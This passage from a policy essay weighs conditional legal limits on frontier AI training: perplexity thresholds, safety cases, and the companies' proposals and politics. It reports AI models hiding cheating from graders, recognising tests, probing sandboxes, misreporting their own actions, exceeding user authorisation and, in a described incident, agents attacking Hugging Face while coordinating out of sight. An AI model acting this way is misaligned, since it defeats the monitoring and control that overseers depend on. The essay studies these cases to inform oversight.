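and its perplexity is exp(L). Lower is better. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to about 45% or more.

Developers can forecast this number quite well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final score on the company's own code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The score also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. But predicting the score is different from predicting what the model will be able to do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that one OpenAI model began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7, though OpenAI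 doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A regulator who set the first limit at 0.7 would be choosing where to pause and examine the model, with little idea of what it could do beyond that point.

Pachocki admits several weaknesses in the measure, and Mint's *Explained* quotes them in full. The most damaging is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

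Comparing different developers' models is also difficult. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. If the first scores 0.76, the second scores 0.84. Scoring by character would fix this, but developers would still have trained on different data. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival that trained on less code would therefore look less capable than it was. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't verify the figures. A regulator could reduce these problems by keeping a varied set of secret texts and scoring every developer's model on them. Even then, perplexity would work best alongside measures of compute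 and direct tests of capability, which is roughly what Pachocki proposes.

### One training run under the law

A law might require approval for any training run above 10^26 FLOP, or any with a forecast log-perplexity below 0.75. A company applying to train the successor to its best model would state how many chips it will use, for how long, and what log-perplexity it expects. Inspectors could check the compute against the company's hardware and the forecast against its smaller runs. They could establish fairly reliably that the law applies, but they couldn't get a list of the new model's capabilities.

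The company then submits a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. An airline's regulator can examine an aircraft, but the AI model doesn't exist yet, so the company's argument has to be about how it will train the model and what will happen if training goes wrong.

OpenAI began developing such arguments in September 2026 with guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a law on pretraining would need more than they provide. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their main elements as alignment, containment and monitoring. A reviewer could test some of the resulting claims much better than others.

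To support a claim that training won't reward bad behaviour, the company would show that people and AI agents had checked the tasks for loopholes and that its graders penalised attempts to exploit them. It would also keep automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, because Baker and colleagues found that a model might otherwise learn to hide its cheating. Reviewers can look for known loopholes, but a more capable model may find others.

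Containment is easier to examine. OpenAI's guidelines call for repeated attempts by partly trained versions of frontier models to break the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model works. A regulator could repeat the attacks with its own staff and models. If the attacks failed, that would show that the sandbox holds against current attackers, but the finished model may be better at breaking it than any of them.

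For monitoring, the company would show that a live system detects misbehaviour and automatically pauses the run before any harm occurs. Reviewers could plant known violations, count how many the system catches and measure how quickly it responds. Speed matters a great deal because a fast agent could do a lot of damage in an hour. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security.

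The claim that the model will be aligned is the hardest to support, partly for a statistical reason. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests, an examiner can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in a thousand, and an agent that did a million tasks could misbehave a thousand times. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million clean tests. This also assumes that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, which the o3 experiment left in doubt. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which that recognition blocks further training, but nobody has a good way to correct a test result for that recognition.

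The next step is the review. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that under OpenAI's guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run. The guidelines also call for "pre-mortems", in which staff explain how the run might go wrong, and a legal reviewer would want to read those explanations. Mowshowitz wants the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto too, and he wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting blocked attempts would give reviewers far more evidence, since successful safeguards otherwise hide the problem.

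Officials could approve the run, refuse it, or approve it up to a certain point. Partial approval suits the present state of the science because it gives examiners something to test. The company might train until the model's score reached 0.76, stop for an examination, and continue if the results were good. A model fresh from pretraining doesn't yet act as an agent, so examiners would have to train a copy with some reinforcement learning to see what it might become. OpenAI's smaller runs in August served a similar purpose.

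At present, examiners can justify a refusal much more easily than an approval. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more willing to exceed what users had authorised. A few clear failures like these are enough to stop a model. If a model shows no failures, it could be safe, the tests could be poor, or the model could have recognised that it was being tested.

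### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive published the most detailed proposal of 2026 on November 30, in the second part of his essay on pacing. Amodei offers it as an early outline, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a full account. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and it would have five elements:

1. Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release. They also report serious incidents.
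2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
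5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The second and fifth elements would create a legal limit on training. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute, and he would let an agency set the values, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. His outline reasonably gives no values, so nobody can yet say how strict the law would be. It would affect the next training run if current models already exceed the threshold, but it might never apply if the threshold is far above them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some AI safety experts think his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

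The third element is meant to make the others verifiable. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. They would examine training pipelines as well as finished models, so they could notice changes that no test of the final product would reveal, such as a grader that rewards cheating.

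Unlike the waiting period in merger law, this one begins when a model is finished and doesn't stop anyone from starting a training run. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. If a company finishes a new frontier model every six months, a 90-day wait leaves the newest model only about three months to help build its successor. The slowdown would be smaller than this suggests, because the previous model can keep helping during the wait.

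Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants in law. According to Mynavi News, it begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and staff may still use the model for safety and security research if the company has judged it safe for internal use. Fourteen days is long enough to run existing tests, but probably too short to investigate a strange result or develop a new test. The trial could still provide useful evidence about the right length if Anthropic reports what its researchers found and how long that took.

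A legal wait would need a definition of "much more capable". Without a good definition, a company could split a large improvement into several small ones and claim that none of them triggered the wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period would prevent this, if regulators had a measure of capability they trusted.

Amodei's essay goes further than a draft bill his company circulated six weeks earlier. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the block. Charlie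 Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been what he thought Congress might pass. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also points out that a company subject to these rules helped to write them.

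### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. If they are right, progress in alignment alone would never be enough to lift every limit.

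They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without doing so. Examiners can measure this by giving a model chances to cheat, recording when it does, and counting how many cases the monitor finds. They don't need to settle whether the model is aligned, which is a big advantage. But they can count only the cheating they can detect without the monitor.

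Monitorability would also be a hard first criterion to meet, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Pachocki's example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. Researchers would have to invent one before developers could continue. Pachocki expects AI to help with this work, but probably not fast enough to keep up with pretraining, which may accelerate. If he's right about the speeds, his limit would stay in place for some time.

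| | Amodei's principles | Anthropic's draft bill | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a limit | Capability thresholds set by an agency | Imminent risk of catastrophe from one of three causes | Capability thresholds based on perplexity and other tests |
| Main safety requirement | Safety measures that match capability | Testing, published findings and independent evaluation | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability |
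| Who could stop a developer | Regulators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not specified |

The last row shows the largest gap between the two companies. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs had called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). So the company has endorsed both parts of a conditional limit, a binding law and a condition for passing each threshold, but has not combined them in one proposal.

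### What happened to voluntary conditions

AI companies had been setting conditional limits on themselves since 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR that year and counts twelve such policies. Anthropic published the first, its responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its ability to follow the required safety procedures.

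Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, defended it a month later in *We're Not Ready*. He wrote that he would choose a worldwide pause if it were up to him, but he supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise that people could accept whether or not they thought the danger was close. Someone who expects no dangerous model for decades loses little by agreeing to stop if one appears. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then precautions Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if necessary. He hoped that companies would test and improve the idea so that regulators could later enforce it.

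Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes some sense for a single company, since its pause may do little good if a less careful developer takes its place. But the original pledge mattered most when competitors were close, because a company with a large lead could wait even without a pledge.

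OpenAI's framework held up better in its first serious test. The 2025 version required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any system that reached the "Critical" level. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended its monitoring rules to all use of the model with tools and applied its strictest controls. Anthropic later delayed a pretraining run even though its policy no longer promised a pause.

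Voluntary conditions can therefore change what companies do, especially after a frightening incident. They are much less reliable when waiting would let a competitor pull ahead, because the company that must obey the condition can also rewrite it. Legislators can rewrite laws too, as California's did after the veto of SB 1047, but they must do so in public, and no developer can do it alone. The history also partly supports Karnofsky's hope. The 2026 legislative proposals borrow heavily from the voluntary policies, and drafters have learned where the difficulties are from years of writing thresholds and missing testing schedules.

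### If nobody has a valid test

A conditional limit with a worthless test is like the coin toss in the first table. The limit becomes a ban if officials refuse whenever they are unsure, and a formality if they approve any case that looks professional. The formality may do harm, because the company can point to its approval after an accident.

Florida's attorney general asked in September for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. To grant it, a judge would have to name someone able to decide which guardrails are good enough, and there is no accepted standard to apply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which might supply one, but the companies would then be helping to write the standard used to judge their own models.

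Supporters of conditional limits can reply that an imperfect test is still useful. Even the test in the table that misses a fifth of dangerous runs is far better than a coin toss. A law can also start with requirements that examiners already know how to check. They can tell a well-isolated training cluster from a poorly isolated one, even if they can't certify a model's intentions. OpenAI takes this approach in its own research, relying heavily on security and sandboxing because it can't yet rely fully on alignment.

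The law has to state whether a company may proceed when the evidence is inconclusive. A temporary ban may be right if the danger is serious enough. It would also give companies a strong reason to pay for better tests. Without one, their incentives are mixed, because a more sensitive test is more likely to stop a profitable model. But if researchers made no progress for years, a legislature would have to decide openly whether it wanted a ban.

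### Training to the test

Developers who know the test can train a model to pass it, which may not make the model any safer. They can also write documents that satisfy the law without changing much. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. A company could have innocent reasons to keep two documents, but a regulator who reads only the one written for the law might miss what the company intends.

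Schools and vehicle regulators deal with a version of this problem by keeping some tests secret and changing them often. AI examiners could do the same, and could then spot a model trained to pass the familiar tests because it would do badly on new ones. They could also require the developer to declare which tests it used in training, and embedded evaluators could check the declaration against the training data.

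None of this fully deals with a model that recognises it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to get better at this and current methods of auditing alignment to work less well. A law that named particular tests could therefore become obsolete within a year or two. A safer law would state its aim, let an agency choose the tests, and fund independent researchers to look for ways to defeat them. Running the law would then include paying for continuing alignment research.

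### The price of proof

A legislature could demand proof of safety as rigorous as what nuclear regulators require. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that reaching that level of understanding could easily take decades. By both Bostrom's and Carlsmith's reasoning, a delay of decades would mean great losses unless the risk kept falling throughout. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexities that aviation and nuclear engineers don't face.

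Karnofsky suggests that developers adopt imperfect rules quickly and revise them, much as they release and improve software. He wants critics to focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on whether companies keep revising them and resolve the open questions. Regulators could similarly begin a conditional limit by asking for reasonable evidence, publish every failed safety case, and raise the standard as methods improved.

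Software companies can recover from a bad release, but nobody can revise a rule after a catastrophe, so revision works only while mistakes are small. This is a reason to start enforcing a conditional limit early, at a level of capability where a wrong approval would probably cause only a contained accident. Officials and developers could then learn how to write and judge safety cases before a mistake could be irreversible.

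### Secrets and foreign reviewers

International approval is also difficult because the evidence in a safety case includes details that governments and companies most want to hide. A reviewer judging whether training rewarded deception needs to see how the developer trained the model. Those methods may be worth billions of dollars, and a rival state could use them to catch up.

AI companies already limit what friendly reviewers at home can see. Mowshowitz reports that they have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The American and Chinese governments would presumably trust each other much less than companies trust these evaluators. Amodei hopes for coordination with China on safety but also wants stronger protection for model weights and confidential algorithms, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια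 στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A foreign official reading an American safety case would need some of the information Amodei wants to protect.

Each government could instead review its own developers under a common standard. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI argues for international standards that include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". The two sides would then exchange conclusions and incident reports but keep their training methods secret. This would protect those methods well, but each side would have to trust that the other had not approved a dangerous run to gain an advantage.

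Reviewers might also learn an answer without seeing the evidence behind it. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international inspectors developed "information barriers" for nuclear weapons. The equipment would measure a sealed container and report only whether its contents met an agreed description, so that nobody learned the warhead's design. The governments never used the system. An AI version might run a foreign reviewer's secret tests on a model inside a sealed computer and release only the scores.

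That could work for perplexity or a test of hacking ability, but it would work badly for a safety case, which depends on judgement and the details of training. A reviewer who saw only the scores could not tell whether the developer had trained the model to produce them. Until researchers develop tests that are hard to game and safe to share, rival states may find it easier to agree on a flat cap on compute, because inspectors can count chips without learning how anyone uses them.

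## Whether safety research weakens or strengthens support for legal limits

Legislators have to support a legal limit before anyone can write the tests for it. Safety research may weaken that support by reassuring them, or strengthen it by exposing failures.

### Moral hazard and risk compensation

People who worry about the reassuring effect often call it moral hazard. Strictly, the term means taking more risk because someone else will bear the harm, as when a fully insured driver parks carelessly. AI developers are already in this position, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the company.

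Safety research makes a given action less likely to go wrong without changing who bears the harm, and people may respond by doing something riskier. This response is called risk compensation, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) distinguishes it from moral hazard in a note. The two probably work together in AI, because a developer that bears little of the harm has less reason to keep a safety improvement when it could trade it for a more capable model.

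Governments can also become complacent. The voluntary White House accord leaves open whether its steps will later become law, and a legislator who finds the companies' promises convincing may see less need for a statute. But President Trump already opposed binding rules, so the accord may be more a result of his opposition than a cause of complacency.

### When safer methods raise total risk

A formula from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows what a developer can do with better safety methods. It gives the safety of a system as

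s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where X is what the developer spends on safety, p is the system's performance and A is how productive the spending is. The exponent θ measures how much safety suffers as performance rises. If θ is 0.5, a 10% rise in performance costs roughly 5% of safety.

Safety research raises A. If it doubles A and the developer keeps spending the same amount, the developer can raise performance by a factor of 2^(1/θ) before safety falls back to its original level. That factor is 4 if θ is 0.5, 2 if θ is 1, and about 1.4 if θ is 2. Safety gets worse overall only if the developer raises performance by more than this, so the danger is greatest where a small increase in performance greatly reduces safety.

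Whether a developer would go that far depends on its rivals. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In each round, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Waiting gives it a chance to learn more, and a state that has fully mastered the technology can't cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, both states get a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is what they call "enmity".

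In one of the paper's examples, e is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. A state has a 25% chance of learning more after each round, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. The paper's rules then give these results as research makes the most powerful version safer.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the two states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
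|---|---|---|
| 22% | Wait, and use the weaker version only if the laggard catches up | 3.7% |
| 16% | Use the most powerful version at once | 17.1% |
| 10% | Use the most powerful version at once | 10.7% |
| 5% | Use the most powerful version at once | 5.3% |

If rushing carries a 16% risk instead of 22%, the chance of disaster more than quadruples, because rushing becomes worth the gamble for both sides. Any further cut in that risk makes disaster less likely. Safety improvements backfire this way only if the rivals are cautious to begin with and the improvement is large enough to tempt them to rush but too small to offset the added danger when they do. There must also be a weaker version of the AI that is quite safe and performs moderately well. Bitter enemies would rush even at a higher risk, so safety research is more likely to help when the race is between them.

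A related model by Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe is more reassuring. Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version with Trager, and its *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But total risk rises only if the breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance in a particular mathematical way. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice. The models may differ partly because states in the first one choose among only a few versions, so a small change can cause a big jump in what they choose.

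Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories and finds that they partly offset improvements in safety research by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. The starting figure of 75% is a forecasting group's judgement, so the proportion of the gain lost is more interesting than the estimated chances of catastrophe.

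*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe moves in a simulated race. Each unsafe move added to the participant's own risk of a setback. The paper concludes that appetite for risk doesn't explain the unsafe choices by itself, because how the opponent played and fear of falling behind also mattered. These results fit the models, though a player in a game has much less to lose than a company.

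Developers can't use safety improvements to pursue more capability if they are already as capable as they can be. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary, where a safety improvement always reduces risk. A legal cap on capability would create such a boundary. In Gan's example, even a rule that held capability research at 50% of computing power would preserve the full safety gain, so that risk fell to 63% instead of 66%. Risk compensation is therefore a good reason to combine safety research with a legal limit rather than abandon the research.

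*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The author argues that without a law, cautious companies adopt each new safeguard and slow down while reckless ones ignore it, until a reckless company leads. The author admits that the weakest premise is that caution slows a company down, and notes that the leading companies had similar capabilities despite different safety standards. The author recommends spending more on policy, preferably without cutting research.

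### The comparison with solar geoengineering

None of these models covers voters. The closest evidence about voters comes from climate policy, in the long-running debate over solar geoengineering. This means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that the mere prospect of it will weaken support for cutting emissions.

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz tested whether learning about a technical response to climate change makes people do less to cut emissions. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), an experiment with more than 650 people, they told only some participants about aerosol injection, then let everyone pay towards cutting emissions. The informed participants paid more, apparently because they saw the technique as a threat. But Raimi and colleagues, in *Framing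 of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (2019), found that Americans who read a description of geoengineering as a major solution worried less about climate change and were less supportive of cutting emissions. A more modest description had less effect.

If the same holds for AI, a safety result's effect on support for legal limits depends largely on how people announce it. For instance, news reports could present the o3 experiment as a near-solution or, if they include its caveat about models noticing tests, as a reason for concern. Companies have an interest in presenting it as a near-solution.

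The comparison is loose in other ways. Spraying particles would leave the greenhouse gases in the air, whereas successful alignment research would remove part of the danger. A voter who cares less about a limit because AI has become safer isn't making a mistake; reduced support is harmful when it falls by more than the risk does. The climate experiments also measured how ordinary people reacted to a short text, while AI law depends on a few hundred legislators who hear from lobbyists every week.

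A survey experiment could easily test whether alignment research makes voters complacent. Researchers would give some voters a report of a successful alignment experiment, give others a report of a failed one, and ask everyone whether they support a legal limit on training. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, the claim that alignment research makes voters complacent is a plausible guess.

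### What the Hugging Face attack caused

There is better evidence that visible failures create demand for law. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. The attack was an accident in safety testing, and outside researchers later drew a set of findings from it.

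Those findings were worse than the first news. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and the company noticed only after the attack. METR published its investigation on August 26. Some of the many political events that followed the attack already had other causes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Connection with the attack |
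|---|---|---|
| July 7 | Illinois adopts its audit law | None, because the attack had not happened |
| July 23 | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | Helped to publicise them, but came too late to explain the drafting |
| August | Senator Sanders demands a pause | He cites the attack as a main reason |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace | He cites METR's investigation |
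| September 30 | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companies | Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role |

Amodei's essay has the clearest connection to the research. He links to METR's account when he describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, a detail he would not have found in a short news item about a hack. He also expects readers to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and answers that similar, milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. But his other reason for slowing down, the faster pace of AI progress, had nothing to do with the attack.

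Sanders's letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which Mowshowitz reprints, shows how politicians use such material. Sanders cites the attack, internal reviews in which Anthropic and Meta found that their own models had also escaped control, and the first use of AI to create new viruses. He then quotes each company's earlier promise to stop if its models became too dangerous, and tells the executives to "stand by your words". The voluntary policies that safety researchers helped to write gave him a standard to hold the companies to. The companies didn't stop development at his request, though OpenAI and Anthropic had their own pauses that summer.

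In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI over the breach. The breach clearly prompted the probe, but it's harder to tell whether METR's report contributed, since a hack of one well-known company by another would probably have interested a Senate investigator anyway.

AI safety was already gaining attention in Washington before the July attack sped up that change. In May, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #73* reported that two powerful new models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had quickly made the subject more visible there. A month later, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the industry's election spending had made AI more visible to voters.

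Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, believes that the attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. Coxon was an Anthropic researcher who left with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin himself wants strong limits, and his claim is a judgement with no measurement behind it. If he's right, a break-in and a resignation built more support than any experiment did, and researchers should expect less political effect from an ordinary paper.

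Research can still shape what people ask for once they are alarmed. Wiblin guesses that overriding the president would take another shock at least as great, and that legislators would then face an angry public that knows far less about the technology than the people who write AI policy now. He expects "ban superintelligence" to be the rallying cry, and he wants experts to draft good laws in advance. An investigation that explains why an accident happened would let drafters address the cause, while without one legislators may pass whatever law is simplest to explain.

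### What voters said in November

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November midterms, with at least 250 seats in the House and at least 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. By then many Americans had turned against AI, but estimates of how many depend heavily on what pollsters asked.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two-thirds said more harm |
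| CBS exit poll | How much AI data centres affected people's vote | A major factor for over half |
| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Academic survey, August | Building data centres in the respondent's community | 65% opposed |

The first result comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and the second from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The October figure need not contradict the exit polls, since a voter can call many things a major factor but name only one as most important. Reason, a libertarian magazine that likes data centres, adds in *It was a data center election after all* (2026) that hardly anyone would have named them as most important in 2024.

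Wiblin also cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. These polls are more relevant to legal limits, but "safety rules" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may not support a law that stops training.

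Anger about data centres is an even weaker sign of support for such a law. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written for The Conversation by the researchers who ran the August survey of 1,000 adults, reports that 28% of respondents raised environmental worries, 15% mentioned their quality of life and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Alignment research can't reduce a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity prices, so progress in alignment would probably leave most of this opposition unchanged.

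Local votes show a similar pattern. Reason counts 41 ballot measures on data centres and says that opponents of the centres won 39, while The Conversation says they won 40 of 41. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. A town that refuses a data centre may slow the supply of computing power a little, but a developer can build elsewhere.

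Wiblin's estimate that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash seems reasonable, though nobody can check it very precisely. The survey researchers found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%, and that a link remained after they allowed for party, ideology and demographics. However, they measured voting intentions in August, and people who disliked Trump had another reason to oppose buildings he was promoting. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes voters united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, possibly because Republicans had turned against data centres too.

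The results of campaign spending were inconclusive too. Public First, a funding network that favours stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Public First also spent $15 million on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, but he lost his primary in June.

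*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Democrats who read the result as permission to act against the industry. Passing a strong law will still be hard. Wiblin explains that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By his count of seats, Democrats voting together would still need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Several Republican senators already want action on AI, but he doesn't see a big enough majority for rules that would slow the race.

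### The charge of regulatory capture

If alarming findings help pass laws, a company that produces them has some influence over those laws. Since well before 2026, critics have accused Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

Critics repeated the charge on November 30, when Amodei published his principles for legislation. Freedom Bunker (2026), a website hostile to the plan, collects the reactions. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules for firms with large legal teams would let established companies write the regulations and then shut others out. He also complained that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who would control the off switch. Another critic accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and then seeking a law to make competitors wait for it.

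One of these accusations treats Anthropic as a leader protecting its position, and the other treats it as a laggard trying to catch up. Both could be partly true if Anthropic fears both Google, which is ahead of it, and the smaller companies behind it. But Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so the burden would fall on a company trying to enter the top group, not on an ordinary start-up. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion.

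Amodei answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, even when this brought accusations of hype and capture, and that it has tried to put caution ahead of speed. He has also said that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models. Neither point proves good faith. Anthropic published the November essay eleven days after the largest stock-market flotation on record, and investors may well value a reputation for caution. It also kept releasing new models that autumn, and defended this by saying it had called for pacing, not a pause.

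AI industry leaders have funded both sides of the argument, so simple regulatory capture doesn't explain the industry's behaviour. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements, yet its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. He backed out of a second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees protested. On the other side, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* says that Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group in the Public First network may legally pay for public education but not for election campaigns. That distinction matters less if the education is about AI safety in an election year.

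A more serious version of the charge is that companies choose what to publish. Freedom Bunker reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development to AI doing AI research, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Amodei's case for a legal waiting period rests largely on that speed-up. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons for the redactions, but legislators are being asked to act on a finding they can't fully examine. A company could also publish only its reassuring results to head off a law.

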